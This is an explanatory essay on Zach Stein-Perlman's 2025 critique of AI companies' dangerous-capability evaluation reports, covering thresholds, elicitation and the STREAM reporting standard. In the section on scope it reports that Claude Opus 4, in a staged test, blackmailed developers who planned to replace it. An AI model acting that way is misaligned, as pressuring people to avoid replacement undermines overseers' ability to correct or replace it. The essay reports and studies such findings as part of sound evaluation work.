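# Zach Stein-Perlman's critique of AI companies' evaluation reports

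## What are AI companies' evaluation reports, and what does Stein-Perlman say is wrong with them?

When an AI company releases a powerful new model, it usually publishes a document describing how it tested the model and why it considers the release safe. Part of that document covers extreme dangers, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into protected computer systems or automate AI research itself. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were claiming their models were safe based on test results that mostly did not show this. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked what AI companies were doing about safety. His short post relies mostly on comparing the companies' conclusions with the numbers they published alongside them.

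### From a score to a safety claim

A dangerous capability evaluation, or eval, tests whether a model could give serious help with something of this kind. In biology it is often a set of questions on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, sometimes with human experts' scores for comparison. In computer security it is often a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A company ultimately wants to know the uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources. Measuring uplift directly requires an experiment with human participants, so much of the published evidence comes from tests that the model takes alone.

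The evaluation report is the part of a system card or model card (the document that accompanies a new model) in which the company gives its eval results and states what it concludes from them. The conclusion matters because of the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Every policy METR studied for the first version of that survey included capability thresholds, the levels of ability at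 which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for biology, for example, was the ability to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

Put together, the two documents make one argument:

1. The model scored X on the evals.
2. A model that scores X is below the capability threshold.
3. The framework requires stronger safeguards only at or above the threshold.
4. So the company can release the model without them.

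The company measures the score and writes the framework, so the argument depends mainly on line 2. That line is hard to establish because the score is a percentage on a test, while the threshold describes what someone could do with the model in the real world. If the evidence shows that the score puts the model below the threshold, the company has ruled out the dangerous capability. A mistake on line 2 would lead the company to leave out safeguards that its own policy requires.

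### The two complaints

For a score to support "not dangerous", the company has to say what score would have indicated danger, and why. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. To judge whether this is reassuring, readers need to know how experts do on the same questions and whether the questions test knowledge that a would-be attacker lacks. A company could reasonably argue that a model is safe because it does worse than experts, or that it is safe even though it does better, because answering questions is a small part of making a weapon. Different evidence would refute each argument, so readers need to know which one the company is making.

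Stein-Perlman's main criticism is that the companies reported scores, some of them high, and then stated a conclusion, mostly without specifying in advance what result would have led them to a different one. OpenAI named no such result for biology, even though its model o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests OpenAI reported.

The other complaint is that poor elicitation can make a model's score too low. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, number of attempts and other effort that testers use to bring out the best a model can do. Testers might withhold a tool that ordinary users have, let the model give up early, or mark a right answer wrong because of its formatting. Users can fix such problems after release, and the model is then more capable than the report showed.

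A little notation helps here, and it also shows that the two complaints are connected. Call the measured score *m*, the score the model would get with the best effort its users could make *c*, and the score that would indicate danger *T*. Leaving aside luck and test answers that leaked into the training data, *m* is a floor: the model can do at least that well, so *m* ≤ *c*. The company needs to show that *c* < *T*. What it has shown is that *m* < *T*. To get from one to the other, it has to show that the shortfall from imperfect elicitation is smaller than the margin it left:

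*c* − *m* < *T* − *m*

Weak elicitation is therefore not disastrous by itself. A company can test with little effort if the model is far below the danger level, and Stein-Perlman had accepted this in earlier writing, provided that the safety margin is large enough. But readers can't check the margin if a report never states *T*, and weak elicitation can greatly understate a model's ability. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts.

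Outsiders usually cannot estimate the shortfall, because companies disclose so little about how they ran their tests. Stein-Perlman says that systematic analysis from public information is impossible, and he calls his own examples of bad elicitation "cherry-picked". His criticism that companies don't explain their reasoning is therefore stronger than his criticism of their elicitation. Anyone can check whether a company explained its reasoning by reading the report, but poor elicitation comes to light only in special circumstances, such as when another group runs the same test and gets a much higher score. His examples prove that large shortfalls happen. A handful of selected cases can't establish his broader claim that reported capabilities are overall "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than the true ones, which is better read as an informed judgement.

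Stein-Perlman criticizes the companies' arguments that their models are safe, which is different from claiming that they released dangerous models. If such an argument fails, it is unknown whether the model is dangerous, and it may well be harmless. For example, Meta concluded from low scores that its models were far from dangerous in cybersecurity, and other researchers then raised the score on one set of the same tests from 5 percent to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman thought that Meta's model did not in fact have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta's reasoning was still "totally wrong". On biology, he wrote in the post that o3's results seemed to suggest dangerous capabilities and certainly did not rule them out. Some weeks later he said he thought the companies' denials of substantial biological uplift were likely wrong, but his criticism of the reports does not depend on that belief.

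### Origin and scope

AI Lab Watch began in 2024 as a one-person project without funding or affiliation. It centred on a scorecard of actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks. Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. The scores were low, and in the evals category the best of seven companies scored 44 percent and four scored 6 percent or less.

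In spring 2025 he announced a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, devoted to the companies' evals. He launched it in beta and called it approximately the only such analysis he knew of. His post of 9 June 2025 condensed that material for a wider audience on the AI Lab Watch blog and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. According to a notice on the AI Lab Watch home page, Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining that site as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else.

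The post covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic because they had published evaluation reports. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats but did not share the results. Amazon mentioned a little adversarial testing of its Nova models but did not share results either. Other companies had apparently run no dangerous capability evals. Although the post criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, they were the most forthcoming companies in the industry.

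Stein-Perlman also left out alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend rather than what it is able to do. A commenter on LessWrong raised one as another example of thin reporting. Anthropic had just disclosed that, in a staged scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed developers who were about to replace it, and the commenter could find only a few lines about this in the system card. Stein-Perlman answered that he had written about capabilities "since that's what (companies say) is load-bearing". A test is load-bearing if the safety claim fails without it. Anthropic spent some thirty pages of the same system card on alignment, but by its own account did not rest its safety claim on them. Companies relied on capability tests because if a model cannot help with a bioweapon, it matters much less whether it would be willing to, or whether a user could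 trick it into trying. That was their argument in early June 2025. Within a few months they had largely changed it, as Stein-Perlman recorded in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*.

### Do evaluation reports matter?

Stein-Perlman added a comment to his own LessWrong post, headed "So what?", that begins "I don't know." He doubted that evals often warn a company of a danger in time for it to respond, which is the usual case for them. He did not expect eval results to greatly affect companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release, partly because he considered the safety frameworks weak, or at least vague. He added that evals could perhaps inform governments, but he did not really see that happening either. He wrote the post because evals are a crucial part of preparing for very dangerous models, the companies were doing them badly and being misleading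 about it, and nobody who knew this had written it up.

Another commenter, Noosphere89, questioned how much the test scores meant because, unlike real tasks, current evals do not require a model to keep track of a long project or keep learning as it works. A model could therefore do very well on the tests and still be of limited use to an actual attacker. That would make Anthropic's very high thresholds defensible and poor elicitation less important. In the notation above, *T* would belong much further up the scale than the scores suggest. This may be right, and it is the sort of reasoning Stein-Perlman wanted to see, but Anthropic had not put it in its report. Noosphere89 agreed that the company's silence about its reasoning was a problem.

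In July 2025, Stein-Perlman criticized xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a discussion thread. xAI had released Grok 4, plausibly the most capable model then available, and he complained that the company had run no dangerous capability evals and had no real safety plan. Another participant thought he was judging xAI by the wrong standard. This person said that safety frameworks seemed "pretty fake", that people would learn little from evals, and that it mattered more what regulation the company was lobbying for.

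Stein-Perlman shared some of the pessimism, but he held that evaluation reports are informative about the company that writes them. If a company declares a model safe based on terrible evals, or evals it has misread, that is "a bad sign about noticing risks when warning signs appear" and about being honest when honesty is unflattering. He was not worried about the risk from the models of the day. On this account, a careless report on a harmless model is still evidence about how the company will act later.

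The critic agreed that honesty about risk was the thing to look for, but thought lobbying was better evidence of it, since a company's public stance on regulation does more to shape the wider conversation. The critic also called many eval results "active propaganda" and said a company that publishes nothing does less harm than one that publishes something misleading, but allowed that some evals and frameworks have real force. Stein-Perlman traced the disagreement to the critic's underlying belief that nothing an AI company was at all likely to do could make it safe to build systems much smarter than people. If so, small differences in how carefully companies prepare hardly matter compared with whether they help prevent such systems from being built. Stein-Perlman rejected that premise, so he thought the small differences were worth tracking.

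The propaganda charge is consistent with Stein-Perlman's reading of the reports, since he had called the companies misleading himself. The disagreement is over whether a bad report is better than none, which depends largely on who reads it. A bad report leaves readers worse off if they take its conclusion on trust, but those who check the conclusion against the scores learn something about both the model and the company. Stein-Perlman could write his post only because three companies had provided scores for him to check.

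Before he stopped, Stein-Perlman did turn to the critic's preferred indicator, the companies' policy advocacy. He surveyed it in the September 2025 issue of *AI Lab Watch*, the most recent in Reletter's listing, and reported that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree. The same month, California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. The Information covered the law together with a breach that AI Lab Watch had pointed out, xAI's release of a model in violation of a safety policy it had published in August. In June, Stein-Perlman had seen little sign that evals would be useful to governments. They have at least one use under a law like SB 53, because finding that a model is below a capability threshold helps determine what the company's own policy, and therefore the law, requires of the company.

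## Did the reports of spring 2025 show that the models lacked dangerous capabilities?

Stein-Perlman examined six conclusions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity from each of the three companies. The companies' own documents mostly support his criticism on biology. The evidence on cybersecurity is more mixed, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had results that suggested their models were safe, though neither clearly said what results would have suggested the opposite.

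The main documents are OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025).

| | Conclusion | Main results | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | o3 was close to the threshold but below it | Above some expert baselines and below others; one test nearly too easy | How scores translate into uplift, and what score would cross the line |
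| Google, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not get users through the key bottlenecks | Rising scores on six multiple-choice tests | Human scores, and details of the expert grading behind the conclusion |
| Anthropic, biology | Sonnet 4 was below the threshold; Opus 4 might not be | 42% in a planning trial, against 25% without the model; 0.55 and 0.635 on virology tasks | Which tests decided the matter |
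| OpenAI, cyber | o3 was below the threshold | 59% of professional challenges; no unaided success on two practice networks | What score on the challenges would be too high |
| Google, cyber | Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the threshold but past an early-warning line | 1 of 13 and 4 of 12 hard challenges | Where either line lay |
| Anthropic, cyber | No catastrophically risky capabilities | Opus 4 solved 2 of 4 network challenges | A formal threshold, and figures for the most realistic test |

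### Biology

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing its biology threshold, but it didn't say where that threshold was. A company has to know where a threshold is to know that a model hasn't crossed it.

OpenAI's four tests don't show where dangerous capability begins either. o3 did so well on long-form questions about the stages of creating a threat that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning that it was becoming too easy to distinguish between strong models. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, every model beat the human average of 40 percent. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, did so, so this test can hardly have separated safe models from dangerous ones.

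The other two tests are less damning than Stein-Perlman's summary suggests. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Only one version of o3, which could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, beat their median score of 42 percent. No version reached the "consensus" score of 54 percent, presumably the experts' pooled answers. On questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing the work, o3 beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts, which was 63 percent, but fell short of the consensus score of 80 percent. So o3 did match or beat experts on three of the four tests, but only against the weaker baselines. OpenAI could have used that gap to argue, for example, that a model is not dangerous while groups of experts still outperform it, but it made no such argument.

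Google justified its multiple-choice tests by saying that the knowledge they cover is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that fails them is less likely to be dangerous. This reasoning applies only if the model fails. Google gave no human scores for comparison and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on all six tests, so the tests could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Google's conclusion had to rest on open-ended questions graded by specialists, who found that the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks. That finding may well be right, but Google published no scores or examples from the exercise.

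Anthropic reported much more detail, which also makes its reasoning easier to fault. It had groups of 8 to 10 people spend up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average. People who also had Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with reporting a trial of this kind.

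Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Five times the 25 percent baseline would be 125 percent. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether this made the higher threshold impossible to reach, though they allowed that the scale might run past 100 percent. Anthropic does not seem to have relied on these thresholds. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic still judged it too close to rule out danger. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 times is better evidence of safety, although Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable.

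Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for this trial and for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons "absurd". Anthropic would have become concerned if a model matched or beat experts on more than 80 percent of the questions. A model exactly as good as the experts would come out ahead on about half. Both Claude models came out ahead on 17 of the 33, so Anthropic counted roughly expert-level performance as "well below the threshold of concern".

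Stein-Perlman does not mention the clearest gap in Anthropic's case that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50 percent would rule out dangerous capability, a score above 80 percent would establish it, and anything in between would require more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent. Anthropic wrote that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true, but the company was trying to rule out dangerous capability, and both scores were too high for that.

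Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, which may well have been below the threshold. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models at length and found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors. But Anthropic did not explain how it weighed these findings against the virology scores, and being weaker than Opus 4 does not by itself make a model safe. Even Noosphere89, the commenter who defended Anthropic's high thresholds, could not see why the company would clear Sonnet 4 and not Opus 4.

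### Cybersecurity

OpenAI gave two reasons for placing o3 below its cybersecurity threshold. The first was that o3 did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, of which it solved 59 percent with 12 attempts at each. Stein-Perlman objected that deep research, OpenAI's tool for long web investigations, had reached 70 percent without using the internet. The text of OpenAI's *Deep research system card* gives 70 percent as the released model's score with browsing and 47 percent as its score without. OpenAI also adjusted the settings and tools of an unreleased version to improve its results without browsing, and Stein-Perlman's figure may come from that run. OpenAI did not state what its high-risk threshold was, but wrote that all these results fell short of it.

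OpenAI did explain why a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets one well-defined task and a guarantee that a weakness exists. A real attacker has to find weaknesses among a lot of noise, link several together and avoid detection. Stein-Perlman asked for this kind of explanation, but it leaves out what score would be too high.

The second reason is stronger. OpenAI built two practice networks, one resembling a small online shop and the other a deliberately easier pair of machines. No model broke into either network alone or with hints, and o3 succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. This comes close to a falsification condition, a result stated in advance that would have changed the company's conclusion, because unaided success would have removed one of OpenAI's two reasons. On the easier network, o4-mini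 reached every milestone unaided and failed only at the final exploit. Irregular, an outside security company then called Pattern Labs, agreed with OpenAI's overall judgement. It found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of 4 hard ones, and concluded that o3 and o4-mini posed no significant risk as tools for attack.

Stein-Perlman conceded that Google's results were low enough to suggest safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 1 of 13 hard challenges in an older set and 4 of 12 in a new one, and Google regarded the hard challenges as the ones that resemble real attacks. But Google did not explain in the card how many solved challenges would correspond to its thresholds, one of which was the ability to cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. The model had also passed an early-warning line, which Google sets well below that threshold to give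 itself time to prepare, but Google did not disclose where the line was. After the model passed it, Google sped up its work on safeguards and retested the next version, which again solved 4 of 12 hard challenges.

Anthropic's case is the hardest to assess, because its Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for cybersecurity. The company named two kinds of test as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. The first was a set of four challenges on networks of several machines, which Anthropic considered realistic enough to make "any success significant". Opus 4 solved two. The second used three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each, which the model attacked with the help of specialised software. Anthropic gave no score for Opus 4 on these, reporting only that it did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, had already passed two of the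 three. Anthropic did not run Sonnet 4 on them. Opus 4 failed most of the hard challenges elsewhere in the suite, so Anthropic's conclusion may be correct, but the results it reported for its key indicators are weak evidence for it.

### How much can elicitation change a score?

Stein-Perlman's examples of poor elicitation concern Meta's cybersecurity tests and other companies' tests of AI research ability. None comes from these six cases, so they don't show that the biology and cyber scores above were too low. Elicitation looked fairly good in cybersecurity, where OpenAI allowed 12 attempts and Anthropic 30, and both supplied standard hacking tools. There was at least one bad sign in biology, since Anthropic gave its models no search or bioinformatics tools on LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory knowledge.

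The Meta example is the most informative, because the researchers who repeated the test varied the tools and the number of attempts separately. Meta's test, part of a suite called CyberSecEval 2, gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The model had to reply with the answer alone, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, let models reason at length, run code, inspect the program with a debugger and check their answers. The rise from 5 to 100 percent belongs to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that Meta had included in its tests:

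| GPT-4 Turbo's score | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Meta's published figure was 0.05, and the Project Zero team got 0.02 when they repeated its method. Most of the gain came from the reasoning and tools. Extra attempts alone achieved little, and under Meta's prompt they produced only partial successes. Weaker models benefited much less, but adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability still raised its best score from 0.26 to 0.72.

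How much extra attempts matter depends on the scoring rule. Under pass@n, a task counts as passed if at least one of *n* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The same model scores higher when it is allowed more tries. If it solves a task in 10 percent of tries, its chance of passing is 10 percent at pass@1, about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) at pass@10, and about 96 percent at pass@30. With browsing, deep research solved about 30 percent of professional hacking challenges at pass@1 and 70 percent at pass@12.

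For tests that give a grade instead of a pass or fail, the equivalent is to keep the best attempt's score. This is more useful than the average only if the user can recognise the best attempt. Someone trying to make a program run faster can time each version and keep the fastest, but in biology people often can't tell which attempt is best. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, and its score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic kept the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct.

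Stein-Perlman's complaint about single attempts concerns AI research tasks, where checking is usually easier. He cited Anthropic's earlier argument for pass@10, that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved without much trouble. He also acknowledged that an Anthropic employee he considered reasonable disagreed, and that he could not yet state the employee's view well. One possible defence of single attempts is that Anthropic's threshold for software engineering required a model to complete tasks reliably, and pass@10 does not measure reliability. His claim that Anthropic allowed only one attempt is also not entirely true of the Claude 4 card, which reports the best run on several research tasks. On 42 hard software problems, though, Anthropic averaged ten runs, and Opus 4 solved 16.6 problems against a threshold of more than 21. Anthropic could have calculated from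 the same runs how many problems the model solved at least once, which would have been useful to readers.

The two remaining examples both involve RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research problems, each of which takes a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 matches a good human solution. On part of this benchmark, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, informally known as Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, which exceeded Anthropic's score for the same model by ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be "a fine reason".

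The jump that Stein-Perlman reported in Gemini 2.5 Pro's AI research score came when Google recalculated the model's RE-Bench result "using METR's methodology". If the scoring method alone can change a result that much, it might also explain much or all of the gap between Anthropic's and METR's results. Anthropic's elicitation may have been good, but readers would still have had little idea what Sonnet 3.7 could achieve over several attempts.

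Google kept its conclusion after the recalculation. It argued that the model's typical attempt reached only about 10 to 30 percent of expert performance, too little to speed up AI research substantially, even though its best attempts sometimes matched or exceeded the human solution. The position is coherent, and readers can disagree with it because Google published both the typical and the best results. The argument is weaker if researchers can run many attempts cheaply and keep the best.

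### Do high scores mean real danger?

Better elicitation can raise a score without making the test more realistic. Glazunov and Brand got a perfect score on Meta's test, but still thought that models needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Every challenge in the test contained a flaw, and the model always had the information it needed to reach it, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

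Ho and Berg found the same problem in biology. They estimated that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. In their view, a poor score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is highly ambiguous. The questions don't measure manual skill in a laboratory or access to equipment, and sceptics consider the lack of these the main obstacle to building a weapon.

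This supports Noosphere89's defence of high thresholds and weakens Stein-Perlman's remark that o3's results seemed to suggest dangerous capabilities. But it doesn't help the companies show that their models were safe, because if high scores are ambiguous, a company whose model gets them needs other evidence to rule out danger. Ho and Berg accordingly thought both that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons and that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution.

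Trials with human participants test more directly whether models add to biological risk. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts the company's planning trial with a similar experiment from 2023, in which other researchers found no statistically significant benefit from AI. By 2025 the benefit was clear, at least for written plans. It is harder to establish whether that benefit carries over to a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to make a difference, and the pilot was far too small to settle the matter. If anything, the internet-only group's success counts slightly against the sceptics, because it suggests that a lack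 of hands-on experience may be less of an obstacle than they suppose.

In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The control group's results would indicate how far inexperience holds novices back, and the difference between the groups would measure the uplift. Ho and Berg had cautioned that even a trial like this could overstate the danger if the tasks were too simple or if it gave participants a laboratory that a real attacker would have to assemble. They also warned that it could understate the danger if participants had less time and determination than someone who meant to build a weapon.

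## What should an evaluation report contain?

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to report their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. He wrote that this "should be easy", whereas better elicitation and "some hard accountability" would take more effort. The reporting does look easy, because a company that has judged a model to be below a capability threshold must already have interpreted the scores and only has to write down how. If the company struggles to do that, its judgement was probably poorly supported.

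Some omissions in these reports would be easy to fix, as a footnote in the post shows. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that its LAB-Bench evaluation had become too easy for the results to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that the new models were below the threshold on LAB-Bench but did not mention that it had stopped trusting the test. Anthropic may have had a good reason to count the test again, and could have explained it in a sentence.

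Elicitation is harder because it takes up skilled people's time, and accountability is harder because a company has to show outsiders evidence that may embarrass it. Stein-Perlman did not spell out what accountability would involve. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, was more specific around the same time. He wanted companies to hire experts with no stake in the outcome to audit the decision and publish their own view of it, including how sure they were. He thought it might be enough instead to publish far more about the tests on which the decision depended, but he understood that companies feared this would spread dangerous information.

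Greenblatt also wanted companies to state their uncertainty, ideally in numbers. He put the chance that a well-elicited o3 was over OpenAI's biology threshold at perhaps 35 percent, but warned that much of his knowledge of the field was second-hand. A similar estimate from the company itself would be very informative, because a company can write "below the threshold" whether its model is almost certainly under it or has a one-in-three chance of being over it. Releasing the model is a very different decision in those two cases.

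His most demanding proposal was for companies that released such a model without the required safeguards because they thought the benefits outweighed the expected loss of life. He argued that they should say so publicly and acknowledge how many deaths they expected. One commenter couldn't imagine a company's lawyers approving such a statement. Another objection in the comments was that admitting a model could help with weapons might encourage people to try, especially if the media covered it. Someone in the same thread suggested that companies report to a third party, which would decide whether they should make the admission public.

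### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) turned general demands like these into a checklist. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a model completes alone. It grew out of an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the authors, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on drafts. The authors also thank Stein-Perlman for feedback, and the standard covers both of his complaints.

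It has 28 criteria in six groups and gives a made-up example of excellent reporting for each criterion. The table shows one shortened example from each group.

| Group | A question from the group | The authors' invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which scores would rule the capability in or out? | Below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting; a higher score calls for more testing |
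| Test construction and grading | If a model graded the answers, did anyone check its grades? | Three microbiologists regraded a random 10% of answers; their grades correlated with the model's at about 0.8 |
| Elicitation | What did the testers do to bring out the model's best? | They kept the best of five answers, gave the model scientific databases and doubled the usual length limit |
| Performance | How did the score change under other conditions? | 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with better supporting software, 63.7% with more resources and the best of five tries as well |
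| Baseline | Under what conditions did human experts take the test? | They had eight hours, the internet but no AI, and $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores |
| Interpretation | What results would have changed the conclusion? | Any three of five listed findings, which the company sent to the British and American government institutes before testing |

The performance example shows how a company could help readers judge elicitation. If the score rises as the model gets more help, readers can consider whether even more help would push it past the threshold for dangerous capability.

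Other criteria concern how the company reached its decision, such as how long the safety team had to study the results before release and whether anyone disagreed. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many criteria took only a few sentences. This supports Stein-Perlman's description of the task as "easy", at least in the amount of work required. In one of their examples, three of the eight core members of a safety team disagree with the risk assessment. Reporting that takes only a paragraph, but few companies would want to publish it.

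Graders mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. They count only what is in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the original benchmark paper. The authors consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A company could get full marks with a poor test and a mistaken conclusion if it disclosed enough for readers to notice the problems. For the same reason, a low mark doesn't mean a model is dangerous, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

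The first version also leaves out trials with human participants and open-ended probing by specialists. Google's biology conclusion rested on the specialists' findings, and Anthropic's planning trial was among its most informative evidence, so a company can report its benchmarks perfectly without explaining its main argument. McCaslin and colleagues did interview people who had run human trials, and they offered some preliminary advice, mainly to disclose how the task was chosen and designed. Anthropic's trial was a paper exercise, and many of those interviewed thought that such exercises, which include drafting an attack plan, were "highly dubious" stand-ins for the real thing.

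### How the spring 2025 reports scored

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all written before the standard existed. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write the standard, chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most of the benchmarks, two of the three scored the reporting independently and recorded their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. They checked the Gemini report slightly less thoroughly, with one initial scorer instead of two.

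That Gemini report is dated 27 June 2025. Stein-Perlman published his post on 9 June, so he was criticising an earlier version. The scores can't confirm his reading of the May card, but they show that Google's later card still lacked human scores for comparison.

The comparison used 23 criteria, because some of the 28 are alternatives (for example, a test has either human graders or an automatic one). For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the criterion at least partly on at least one benchmark. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in enough detail, and stating a falsification condition.

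Those 16 criteria combine the best of what the companies did, and each report fell well short of meeting them all. Google's report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria on any one benchmark, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on questions about laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 on the long-form questions that o3 had nearly mastered. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Google reported confidence intervals for its virology test, which the other companies did not, but it left out the human scores that they included.

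The results strongly support Stein-Perlman's main complaint as it applies to biology. Scoring against a checklist involves judgement, and he advised on this one, but anyone can check whether the three reports state what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic came closest, since it published thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how the results would combine to change its conclusion. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for internal use, so its remaining step is to publish them.

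Reed and colleagues also worked out what some of the missing details would have shown. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test than the model did. Even so, anyone who sees the expert scores will want to know why a model at roughly expert level is not dangerous, a question Google's original chart gives readers little reason to ask.

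Their o3 example concerns the format of a test. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the non-profit SecureBio, in which the model picks one correct option per question. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. The single-answer format may have been too easy to separate them. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference. It did clearly explain a format change for the protocol questions, which it had made harder by removing the multiple-choice options.

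### Why companies withhold details, and what could replace them

Companies have some good reasons for saying less than this. An attacker could learn something from a detailed question about modifying a pathogen. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. A full account of elicitation might help attackers get more out of a model, or help competitors build a better one. And a company may prefer to weigh all its evidence together instead of committing to a numerical rule, especially while the science is new.

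Reed and colleagues answer each of these objections. A company can black out the pathogen's name and leave the rest of the question readable, as OpenAI did in 2024, and one example question reveals very little of a test. If elicitation details are too sensitive to print, the company can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then states publicly whether the work followed good practice. A company that prefers to weigh everything together can still publish an indicative set of results that would have led it to conclude the risk was higher, and revise the set if it learns more.

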